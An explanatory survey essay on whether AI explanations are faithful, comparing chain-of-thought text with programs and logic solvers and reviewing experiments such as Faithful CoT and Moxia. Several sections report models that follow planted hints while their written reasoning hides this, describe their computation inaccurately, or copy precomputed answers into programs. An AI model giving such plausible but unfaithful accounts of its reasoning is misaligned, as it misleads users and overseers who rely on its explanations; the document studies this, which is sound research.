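# Logic, programs and And-Or graphs as a basis for verifiable AI reasoning

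## What it means for an explanation to show how an answer was produced

A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, usually gives reasons for its answers in ordinary sentences. Other systems work out the answer through a structured representation of the reasoning, which has a stricter form. It can be a computer program, a set of logical formulas, or an And-Or graph, which breaks a goal into parts that are all required (And) and alternatives of which one suffices (Or). Conventional software runs the program, solves the formulas or searches the graph to produce the answer.

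Supporters of structured representations argue that such representations explain an answer faithfully because the software computed the answer from them, while reasons in ordinary language may be just a story that accompanies the answer. The argument has some merit, but it depends heavily on the word "explain", which people use for several different virtues.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader. It is correct if its statements are true and its steps lead to the right answer. The first two definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which found that many researchers conflated faithfulness with plausibility.

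An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the others. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, includes the problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Pythagoras's theorem gives 13 cm for the third side, so the answer is 30 cm. If a system instead adds the legs to get 17 cm for the third side and answers 34 cm, an explanation that reports exactly this is faithful, even though it is wrong and won't convince anyone who knows the theorem.

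A second system finds a stray note in its input giving the answer as 31 cm, and copies it. It then prints a derivation in which 25 + 144 equals 196, whose square root is 14, so that the sides add up to 31. This explanation is plausible, and a hurried reader may well accept it, but the sum is really 169 and the derivation played no part in producing the answer. A third system looks up the 13 from a 5-12-13 triangle in memory, but prints a valid proof in notation too dense for any reader to follow. That explanation is correct, but it does not persuade anyone or describe the look-up.

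Distinguishing "correct" from "faithful" matters most when a system errs. Someone repairing the first system needs to know about the 17 cm, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human-supplied right answers. The original version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* combined the two ideas by requiring a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct" as well. Barez and colleagues (2026) improved the definition in the revised version, where they no longer treat sound reasoning as a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly.

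An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Readers cannot protect themselves by judging the explanation's quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

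Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it shows how the answer was produced. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights misreport what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness to the reader as a separate property from faithfulness and plausibility.

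### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. For the triangle, the model would name the theorem, work out 25 + 144 = 169, take the root and add up the sides. Researchers adopted chain of thought because it often raises accuracy, but it also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many people treat it as one. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it is such a record. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

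The way a language model produces text gives no guarantee that the reading is right. The model writes a small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text that precedes it. Write *x* for the question, *c* for the chain of thought, *y* for the answer and *M* for the model. Then

- *c* ~ *M*( · | *x* )
- *y* ~ *M*( · | *x*, *c* )

where "~" means that the model draws the text on the left from the probabilities it assigns, given the text after the bar. The question appears in both lines. It can affect the answer through the chain, and it can also affect the answer directly, and nothing forces the model to use the first route. The chain comes earlier in time, but as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out, coming earlier does not make it a cause.

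A chain of thought also differs from the network's computation because it is a single sequence of steps, while many components of the network work in parallel. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that the model used something like a look-up table for sums of roughly that size alongside a calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying.

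### The evidence on whether the text is faithful

In early experiments from 2023, Turpin and colleagues placed worked examples before a multiple-choice question and ordered the examples' options so that the correct one was always at the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. Instead, they contained detailed arguments for the wrong option. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe a variant in which a user suggested an answer, with much the same result.

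Those prompts were designed to mislead the model, whereas Lanham and colleagues used ordinary questions and tampered with the chain of reasoning. They sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, using a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In one test they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same however much of the chain is missing, the chain probably did not produce it.

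How often the chain changed the final answer varied by task, from less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions to more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The chain's effect on accuracy was a poor guide to how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain improved the score by only about one point, yet AQuA was the only task where the answers depended on it more.

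Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests for hidden uses of the chain. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not seem to explain the benefit. Paraphrasing it made little difference, which is evidence against a secret code in the wording. They also found that on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than one with 175 billion did. This is probably because a model that can answer unaided relies less on the written steps. They acknowledge that all this evidence is indirect, because they could not observe the real process independently and compare the text with it.

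Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test the point about difficulty more sharply. They planted an error in one step, cut the chain of reasoning there and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, on grade-school maths problems, 94.5% of the continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and 3.9% followed it to a wrong answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 40.9% ended in a wrong answer. The planted errors differed between the two sets, so Jia and Mu also put numerical errors into the harder arithmetic problems, where 64.5% carried through. Their models had seven to nine billion parameters, and the exact rates may not transfer to much larger ones, but the direction agrees with the 2023 results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also reports that reasoning tends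 to be faithful where the model needs it to perform the task.

Unfaithful chains also occur without any tampering. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model may answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two chains must then contain reasons that do not settle its answer.

When Redwood Research reran the hint experiment on thirty models in 2026, every one sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a hint pointed to, although Anthropic had stated in the documents accompanying some of its newer models that those models hardly used such hints any more. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and their visible reasoning rarely mentioned that they had done so. The faithfulness figures need some caution because many newer closed models show the user only a summary of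 their chain of thought, and because the scores shifted a good deal depending on which language model Redwood used as a judge.

### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

Researchers disagree about what a hint's absence from a chain of thought proves. Barez and colleagues argued in July 2025 that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Part of their evidence is a hint experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the revised version of their paper, they say each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the steps should disclose every critical cause.

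Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text cannot record everything that happens in a large network, so it may leave out the hint without misdescribing what happened. A test that only checks whether the text mentions the hint cannot tell whether the text is unfaithful or just incomplete.

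They first reproduced the usual finding: with three small models, at least 80% of the chains written after a successful hint failed to mention it. They then ran other tests on the chains that failed. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and the figure reached as high as 60%. So a fair number of these chains did influence the answer.

Next they sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, the chance rose to nearly 90% at sixteen attempts for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more attempts barely raised the chance for the small models.

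The most telling experiment separates the two routes from question to answer. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint added, *c*ₕ the chain that the model writes after seeing the hint, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Averaging over questions, Zaman and Srivastava measured

- direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the chain written under its influence is kept. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The chain therefore carried part of the hint's influence, even where it didn't mention the hint.

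This is good evidence that the text often contributes to the answer. The sampling result is weaker, because a user normally sees one chain and isn't helped by a mention of the hint in another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava address the concern that they are selecting favourable runs, arguing that luck alone would not produce such different curves for different hints. They also report that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although their results with the other tests held up on a stricter subset.

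The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain may omit much of the computation and that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable degree of it remains a danger. They have the stronger point for someone who wants to know why a system answered 31 cm, because an explanation that leaves out the note that supplied the 31 has failed, whatever the failure is called. In many of Zaman and Srivastava's settings, the direct effect was also substantial, so part of the hint's influence bypassed the text.

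### Closing the direct route

Structured representations are meant to shut off that direct route. They use a formal language, that is, a language such as Python or first-order logic whose every expression has an exactly defined meaning. For the triangle, one line of Python is enough:

`5 + 12 + (5**2 + 12**2) ** 0.5`

A solver is conventional software that computes an answer from such a representation, such as an interpreter for a program, a theorem prover for logical formulas, or a planner for a planning problem. The interpreter returns 30.0 for this line every time. A translator, usually a language model, first has to turn the user's question into the line of code. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes solver-based methods as translating the question into symbols, solving, and translating the result back. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*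 (2024) reports that Faithful CoT, an early system of this type, used Python and two more specialised formal languages.

With *r* for the structured representation and *S* for the solver, the two lines from before become

- *r* ~ *M*( · | *x* )
- *y* = *S*( *r* )

The second line no longer contains the question. *r* is an executed representation when the system can produce the answer only by having the solver compute it from *r*.

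### The case in four premises

Anwar and colleagues set out both the attraction of this design and its weak points in their survey of open problems in AI safety. They neither number their points nor present them as a single argument, but one can reconstruct the case for structured representations from their discussion as four premises:

1. The solver computes the answer from the representation and from nothing else.
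2. The representation has an exact meaning.
3. The representation expresses the question that the user asked.
4. The representation is small and clear enough for a person to inspect.

The first premise removes the problem with chains of thought, provided that it is true of the system. If the language model answers by itself whenever the program crashes, the premise is false for those questions. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" before verifying it. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of a network's input. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

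The second premise is that words in a natural language change meaning with context and reader, whereas each construct of a programming language has one mathematically fixed interpretation. Formal verification tools can therefore check mathematically whether a program meets a stated requirement. Anwar and colleagues call programs "complete" explanations because a program specifies precisely how the answer is produced.

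Together these two premises establish that the representation explains the computation. This is a real gain over a chain of thought, but it does not ensure that the computation answers the question asked or that a person can understand the explanation. Suppose the translator misreads "perimeter" as "area" and writes `5 * 12 / 2`. The interpreter returns 30.0, which happens to be the right number. The program shows exactly how the interpreter got that number, but it calculates the area instead of the perimeter. Both premises also hold for a language model whose parameters and input are written out in full and whose random choices are fixed. It computes its answer from those numbers alone, and each multiplication has an exact meaning, but reading through the calculation would not help anyone understand the answer.

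In the area example, the third premise fails. Anwar and colleagues place the problem in the step from an open-ended problem to a formal specification, where the ambiguity of ordinary language returns and again allows plausible but unfaithful reasoning. Mistranslation is the simpler form of the problem. *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a language model with logic solvers, states that its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

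The harder form of the problem concerns why the translator wrote the program it did. If the stray note is put back into the input, a language model might write a program that sets the third side to 14, and the interpreter would then return 31. The code shows how 14 led to 31, but not why the third side was set to 14. The hint can no longer affect the answer directly, but it can still do so through the representation, just as it could through the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues grant that running a program makes it the thing that produces the answer, but add that some of the problems they studied, such as reasoning made up to fit a conclusion already reached, may also affect methods of this sort. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the solver's work without being faithful to the whole system, and the solver cannot supply the missing part because it never receives the question.

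The fourth premise limits the method to a narrow range of tasks. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues judged that program-based reasoning applied only to tasks that admit a formal specification, such as mathematical ones, and they named open-ended question answering as a milestone still ahead. How much of that limit remains is a question of scale and range. But they also warned that some computations, including aspects of perception, may be too complex to write as a program that a person can read, and better translators would not remove that doubt. A self-driving car's program can contain a readable line that checks whether there is a cyclist in the image, but a neural network does the recognising. The program's structure then explains how the car used the result, but not how the network arrived at it.

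Length is a problem even when no perception is involved. Anwar and colleagues describe a trade-off for explanations in natural language: a short one leaves things out, and a complete one may be so long that readers overlook its errors. An executed program cannot leave steps out, because the solver cannot run without every step. Length also ties the fourth premise to the third, because reading the representation is one of the main ways a person can check that it fits the question. Anyone can see that `5 * 12 / 2` is an area. The same slip in ten thousand lines of code could easily go unnoticed, even though the program would still be a complete account of how the solver got its answer.

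## Programs that are run to get the answer

One line of Python was enough for the triangle. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Faithful CoT, which extends the idea to longer problems, including some that do not look like calculations.

In the translation stage, a language model reads the question and six to ten worked examples, then writes a program that alternates English comments with lines of code. In the problem-solving stage, a solver runs the code to get the answer.

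The formal language depends on the task. Arithmetic problems are translated into Python. The translator turns requests to a kitchen robot into goals in PDDL, a language for planning problems. If a user has spilled a coke and wants help cleaning up, the goal might be that the coke is in the trash and the user has a sponge, and a planner then computes the robot's movements. Questions that need general knowledge are translated into Python or Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules. For family relationships, Lyu and colleagues created a small notation, and their solver combines relationships using fixed rules, such as that the son of a daughter is a grandson.

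### The shingling problem

One of their examples concerns two roofers. Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. How many minutes does Royce take? The translator was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and it produced three lines with a comment above each:

| What the comment covers | Code | Value once the line has run |
|---|---|---|
| Rob's time in minutes; needs no earlier step | `minutes_rob = 2 * 60` | 120 |
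| Royce's time in minutes; needs step 1 | `minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40` | 280 |
| The final answer; needs step 2 | `answer = minutes_royce` | 280 |

The first line converts Rob's 2 hours into 120 minutes. The second doubles that to 240 and adds 40. The third only marks the result as the answer, and the interpreter returns 280, which is right.

With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model wrote that Royce takes 2 × 2 + 40 minutes, turned this into 80 + 40, and answered 120. Another method, which splits the question into smaller ones in English, produced the same expression and the answer 84. Both attempts mix hours with minutes and also miscalculate the expression, which equals 44.

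The interpreter prevents only the second mistake. If Codex had written `2 * 2 + 40`, Python would have returned 44. Codex had to convert the hours when it wrote the program, and this time it did so correctly.

### The comments are not part of the computation

Each comment in a Faithful CoT program contains a subquestion, a list of the earlier subquestions it depends on, and the words in the problem or the outside fact that support it. The comments make the program easier to read for people who cannot code. Lyu and colleagues suggest that these users could correct the system by editing a subquestion.

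Python ignores comments, however. If someone changed the first comment so that Rob took 3 hours, or deleted all the comments, the interpreter would still return 280. Only the code is executed, so the guarantee of faithfulness does not cover the comments.

The comments can still influence the answer earlier, while the translator is writing the code. The translator writes each comment before the code beneath it, so the comment may or may not guide that code, roughly as an ordinary chain of thought may or may not guide an answer.

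How much the comments guide the model seems to depend on the formal language. Removing all the comments from the worked examples barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems (72.3% with comments and 72.8% without). On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 9.3%. Codex had seen a great deal of Python, the language used for GSM8K, in training. It could not have seen the custom notation for relatives used for CLUTRR, so the comments probably helped it work out what to write. Restoring a single introductory line, which told the model to answer a series of subquestions, raised accuracy on CLUTRR to 39.6%.

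In practice, the comments sometimes don't match the code. Lyu and colleagues inspected 100 wrong answers on GSM8K and found 24 in which the subquestion was right but the code failed to answer it. A user who read only the English would have found nothing to correct. In another program, the translator wrote a subquestion asking how many weeks there are in 5 weeks. The comment cites as support the fact that a week has 7 days, but the code beneath it sets the value to 5 without using that fact. This mismatch did no harm.

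The team also tried to make the code match its comments. They required each piece of code to use exactly the earlier results that its comment listed, and they ruled out circular dependencies. Between 1.0% and 8.9% of the programs broke at least one of these rules, depending on the dataset. Enforcing all of them lowered accuracy on every set of maths problems, by up to 5.9 points. Even then, a line that subtracts could pass under a comment that describes a sum, because the rules only compare which earlier results a step uses.

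### Results on ten datasets

The experiments date from September 2022 to January 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. In March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the version of Codex used for the main results, so most other researchers can no longer reproduce them exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model always chose the most likely next piece of text.

| Dataset | Type of question | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT |
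|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | maths word problems | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | maths word problems | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| MultiArith | maths word problems | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | maths word problems | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan | requests to a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Date Understanding | working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | whether a sports claim is plausible | 98.6 | 99.1 |
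| StrategyQA | yes-or-no general knowledge | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| CLUTRR | family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |

Faithful CoT did better than chain of thought on nine of the ten datasets. Among the maths datasets, the gain was largest on GSM8K, whose problems take up to eight steps, and there was almost no gain on ASDiv, where most problems take one or two. Sampling forty attempts per question and taking the most common answer gave part of the GSM8K gain without programs, raising chain of thought to 78.0%. The same procedure raised Faithful CoT to 80.0%. On CLUTRR it widened the gap, with chain of thought at 45.7% and Faithful CoT at 71.9%.

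Two other groups were working on nearly the same method, Gao and colleagues with Program-Aided Language Models (PAL) and Chen and colleagues with Program of Thoughts. In both, the model writes Python without the structured comments, and both groups aimed for accuracy rather than explanation. Lyu and colleagues imitated the two methods by removing the comments from Faithful CoT, and on six of the ten datasets the scores were within two points of the full method's. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that PAL itself scored 72% on GSM8K, almost the same as Faithful CoT. PAL's answers are also just as faithful to the code as Faithful CoT's, because in both systems an interpreter computes the answer from the program.

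### What running the program contributes

Lyu and colleagues tested how much the solver mattered by having Codex write the program and then give the answer itself, without running the program. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to 21.5%. On SayCan, which had 103 test requests, accuracy rose by 2.9 points according to the paper's text and 1.0 according to its table, equivalent to three requests or one. The planner had little to do on SayCan because the robot has only three kinds of action and each part of a goal corresponds almost directly to steps in the plan.

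On GSM8K, Codex scored 72.3% when an interpreter ran its programs, 21.5% without the interpreter, and 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought. A chain of thought usually includes the intermediate numbers, while the program contains expressions such as `minutes_rob * 2 + 40` with no values filled in. Without an interpreter, the model had to produce the final number in one step. The fall of 50.8 points therefore measures how much the programs depend on being run. The nine points between 63.3% and 72.3% are a better guide to what the whole method gained over ordinary reasoning.

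The gain can be much bigger on harder calculations. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, graph problems and optimisation. The models got 17.2% of answers right when they reasoned in English and 48.8% when they wrote a program and an interpreter ran it. The gap grew as the problems got harder. Models that wrote programs but simulated running them did about as well as those that reasoned in English. The six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not among the strongest of 2026, though Tong and colleagues report that a smaller test on frontier models gave generally similar results. All 40 tasks have a definite procedure and a checkable answer, and an interpreter is likely to be most useful on tasks of this kind.

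### Faithful programs that reason badly

Codex's program for a problem about breakfast shows that an answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. In the problem, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. The task is to find the difference between the two outcomes after 5 weeks. He would be 6.25 pounds lighter or 8.75 pounds heavier, so the answer is 15 pounds. The program multiplied both rates by 5, but then subtracted one result from the other as though both were gains, which gives 2.5.

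The program is a good explanation of the answer 2.5. Anyone who reads it can find the minus sign, and changing it to a plus will certainly change the answer to 15. Lyu and colleagues point out that with an ordinary chain of thought, a user can correct a mistake, have the model answer again, and still get the wrong number.

Errors of fact are harder to spot because they may arise almost entirely outside the solver. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the translator first writes down that an apple has a density of about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. It then turns these into two Datalog facts and adds a rule that the apple sinks if it is denser than water. The interpreter compares 0.75 with 1 and returns "No". The language model had to recall the densities and recognise that density is what matters. If it had recalled 1.2 for the apple, the interpreter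 would have followed the program just as faithfully and returned "Yes".

StrategyQA consists of questions like this, and it is the only dataset where Faithful CoT did worse than chain of thought. Faithful CoT scored 63.0%, slightly below the 63.9% that Codex scored with no written reasoning. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that chain of thought got right and their method got wrong. In 29% of them the Datalog was invalid, and in another 24% the model never stopped generating subquestions. Given the question of whether potatoes are native to Europe, it correctly traced them to the Andes, but then generated questions about which continent the Andes are in, what contains that continent, and so on through the universe to a "Quindecaverse". In one of the less obvious failures, the model correctly noted that two television series were different but encoded them as the same.

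Lyu and colleagues thought that more training on Datalog would help. On the DebugML site, they report that GPT-4, a stronger general model, raised the GSM8K score to 95.0% but did not help on StrategyQA. It scored 54.0% on that benchmark's yes-or-no questions, which is little better than guessing.

Correct answers can also come from guessing. For a sample of correct answers, the team asked people to judge whether the comments and code were correct too. At least three people rated each program, except for the robot plans, which the researchers rated themselves. The raters approved 92.0% of the programs for maths word problems and 100% of those for Sports Understanding, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA. Raters make mistakes, and the researchers judged every complaint they checked on CLUTRR to be unfounded, but they rejected only 8.3% of the complaints on StrategyQA. One program correctly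 answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, after wrongly stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

Comparing answers with an answer key will not reveal bad reasoning of this kind. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*, a 2025 paper, instead checks whether a generated program uses the mathematical idea that the problem calls for, such as Euclid's algorithm for finding a greatest common divisor. This test is stricter, but perhaps too strict in some cases, since a program that tries every possible divisor is slower than Euclid's algorithm but still sound.

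Lyu and colleagues limited their guarantee to the problem-solving stage and acknowledged that "the Translation stage is still opaque". For example, a reader cannot tell from the Martin program why Codex wrote a minus sign.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

Today's translators are often reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the program. They can use it to plan the code, but they mostly use it to work out the answer, according to *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026).

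Researchers gave three recent open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) problems about scheduling meetings, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. But of the 2,000 chains of thought, 85% contained attempts to solve the problem, and in 77% those passages alone contained a complete answer. Another language model did most of the labelling. It agreed with the reference labels at least 90% of the time, but the researchers could check only small samples. The study omits the strongest closed models because their makers release only summaries of the chain of thought.

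Most of the solving done in the chain of thought was redundant, because the program usually computed the answer from scratch. But Amonkar and colleagues found that 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took some or all of the answer from the chain of thought. Of these, 47 printed a ready-made answer, 88 had part of the answer fixed and 28 steered the search towards it. Suppose the task is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in three chairs, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in the first chair, and the model has already settled on the order Ann, Bob, Cy. A program of the first kind would print this order. One of the second kind might fix Ann in the first chair and work out where the other two sit. One of the third kind might run a full search, but try the seats in an order that makes Ann, Bob, Cy come up first.

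The printed answers are the most serious case for anyone who relies on the program as an explanation. If the program for the triangle is just `print(30)`, it technically counts as an executed representation, but it is worthless as an explanation. All the reasoning happened in the chain of thought, and a reader can't tell from the program whether that reasoning was sound.

When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently found the right answer. When it was correct, all 26 programs that printed it passed the usual test, which checks only the output. The numbers are small, and 40 of the 47 printed answers came from one model on one dataset, so printing the answer may not be common elsewhere. Of the 84 programs that searched independently, 37 still produced the same wrong answer as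 the chain, perhaps because the model had misread the problem from the start.

Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the amount of solving by only about a quarter. A much better remedy was to hide the numbers. The researchers replaced each name, time and place with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Split the question into its structure *s* and its values *v*, and the two stages become

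- *r* ~ *M*( · | *s* )
- *y* = *S*( *r*, *v* )

The model *M* writes the program *r* without access to the values *v*, so it cannot compute the answer *y* and copy it in. In the shingling problem, it would have to write something like `D1 * 60 * 2 + D2`, where `D1` is Rob's hours and `D2` is the extra minutes. Hiding the values cut the text used for solving by 97%, and accuracy did not fall. The experiments covered only two models and only scheduling problems, where the values are easy to separate from the structure. Hiding the values would be much harder in the sinking apple problem, because the apple's density is not in the question and has to come from the model.

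### Writing the explanation from the computation

Hiding the values keeps the answer out of the program, but the comments can still fail to match the code. Moxia (Alessio Bruno, 2026), a system for mathematics problems, avoids this mismatch by calculating first and then writing the explanation from a record of the steps.

Moxia contains 5,741 routes, each for one form of problem. A text pattern recognises the form, a small language model (Qwen 2.5 7B) restates the problem in a fixed format, and a conventional program called a handler does the mathematics. About three quarters of the routes do not need the language model. Moxia gives no answer if no pattern matches, the model cannot restate the problem, or the handler cannot solve it.

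One of Bruno's examples asks how many ways 7 people can sit around a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The language model outputs only `CircularNokAdjacent n=7 k=3`. The handler first seats the other 4 people around the circle, in 3! = 6 ways. This leaves 4 gaps, and Pierre, Rosa and Thomas can fill three of them in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144. The handler records each step, the rule that justifies it and the result. A separate component turns this record into sentences. It has no access to the original problem and uses no language model, so it cannot add a reason that isn't in the record.

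This is stronger than Faithful CoT's comments, which the translator writes before anything has run, but it still relies on each handler to record its own steps accurately. The recording Bruno added cannot affect the answer, so a mistaken record can accompany a correct answer. Automatic checks before each release are meant to catch such mistakes. Similar mistakes occurred in another part of the system, which writes a formal theorem to accompany many of the answers. When Bruno first had software check the theorems for the test problems, two were false even though the answers were correct. One had lost a coefficient, and the other had taken a vector from the wrong place. Bruno fixed both before publishing the results.

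Moxia correctly answered 4,780 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. It gave no wrong answers and declined the other 220 problems. All but ten of the correct answers came with a derivation. But Bruno acknowledges designing the routes with these problems in view, so the result shows how many of MATH's problem types the routes cover, not how well Moxia would do on new types. Thirteen general-purpose procedures produced 14.5% of the correct answers overall, and 5% of those at the hardest level. The rest came from routes for specific forms of problem, so extending Moxia to new kinds of problem mostly means writing more routes.

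Grade-school word problems are a better test of how Moxia performs outside its usual domain. On GSM8K, it answered 1,100 of the 1,319 questions and got 929 right. That is 84.5% of the questions it attempted but 70.4% of the whole set, slightly below Faithful CoT's score with Codex. On GSM-HARD, another set of word problems, only 68.4% of its answers were right. Bruno attributes such errors to the language model's restatement of the problem. When the restatement is plausible but wrong, the problem is "solved faithfully and wrongly", and the handler cannot detect the error.

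Human programmers can introduce the same kind of error. A user of an earlier version asked for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a fair die. The language model restated the question correctly, but the handler had no instructions for "greater than", so it counted no favourable outcomes and returned 0 instead of 1/3. Bruno changed the handler to decline any condition it does not recognise.

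## Logical formulas passed to a solver

A program lists the steps of a calculation in order, whereas logical formulas only state what is true, and a solver has to find the steps to an answer. *Logic-LM* argues for using formulas on some problems because people often solve puzzles by elimination or by trying out cases, which is awkward to write as a sequence of commands. With formulas, the translator can write down each clue and leave the rest to the solver.

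The drawback is that the formulas do not contain the reasoning. A reader can follow the shingling program from Rob's 2 hours to Royce's 280 minutes, but twenty formulas show only the premises, not which of them matter or how they combine. That information is in the solver's steps, so an explanation of the answer has to include some account of the solver's steps.

### Entailment and how solvers establish it

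Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. Take these four premises:

- p
- if p then q
- if q then r
- s

Let p stand for "the pipe has burst", q for "the cellar is flooded", r for "the boiler is off" and s for "it is Tuesday". Each statement is either true or false, which gives 16 combinations. Only one combination makes all four premises true, and r is true in it, so the premises entail r. With 40 statements there would be more than a trillion combinations, so solvers normally use rules of inference instead of listing them all.

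Forward chaining starts from the known facts. The fact p and the rule "if p then q" give q, and then q and "if q then r" give r. Backward chaining starts from the goal. To prove r, the solver looks for a rule that concludes r and finds that it needs q. To prove q it needs p, which is a premise. (An And-Or graph records this splitting of goals into smaller goals.)

To prove a conclusion r by refutation, a prover adds "not r" to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If the premises and "not r" cannot all be true together, then r must be true whenever the premises are. The prover first rewrites each rule as an "or" statement, so that "if p then q" becomes "not p or q". It then applies resolution, which takes two statements where one contains a part and the other contains its opposite, removes those two parts, and joins what remains into a new "or" statement.

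1. "Not q or r" and "not r" give "not q".
2. "Not p or q" and "not q" give "not p".
3. "Not p" contradicts the premise p.

Many questions also allow the answer "uncertain". Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), who compared solvers with chain of thought on deductive problems, handle this answer by testing both a statement and its negation. The statement r is true if adding "not r" to the premises causes a contradiction, and false if adding r does. If neither does, the answer is uncertain, as it would be here without the rule "if q then r".

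### Logs, proofs and minimal contradictory sets

A search usually includes steps that the proof doesn't need. Suppose a prover combines every pair of statements it can. On its first pass through the example, it derives q, "not q" and "not p or r". On the second pass, it finds that q contradicts "not q". The log lists all these steps, but a proof keeps only those the contradiction depends on, so it leaves out "not p or r".

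A minimal contradictory set consists of starting statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were removed. In the example, the set contains p, the two rules and "not r". If p is removed, for instance, the other three statements are true when p, q and r are all false. The statement s is not in the set, because the other four statements contradict each other whatever day it is.

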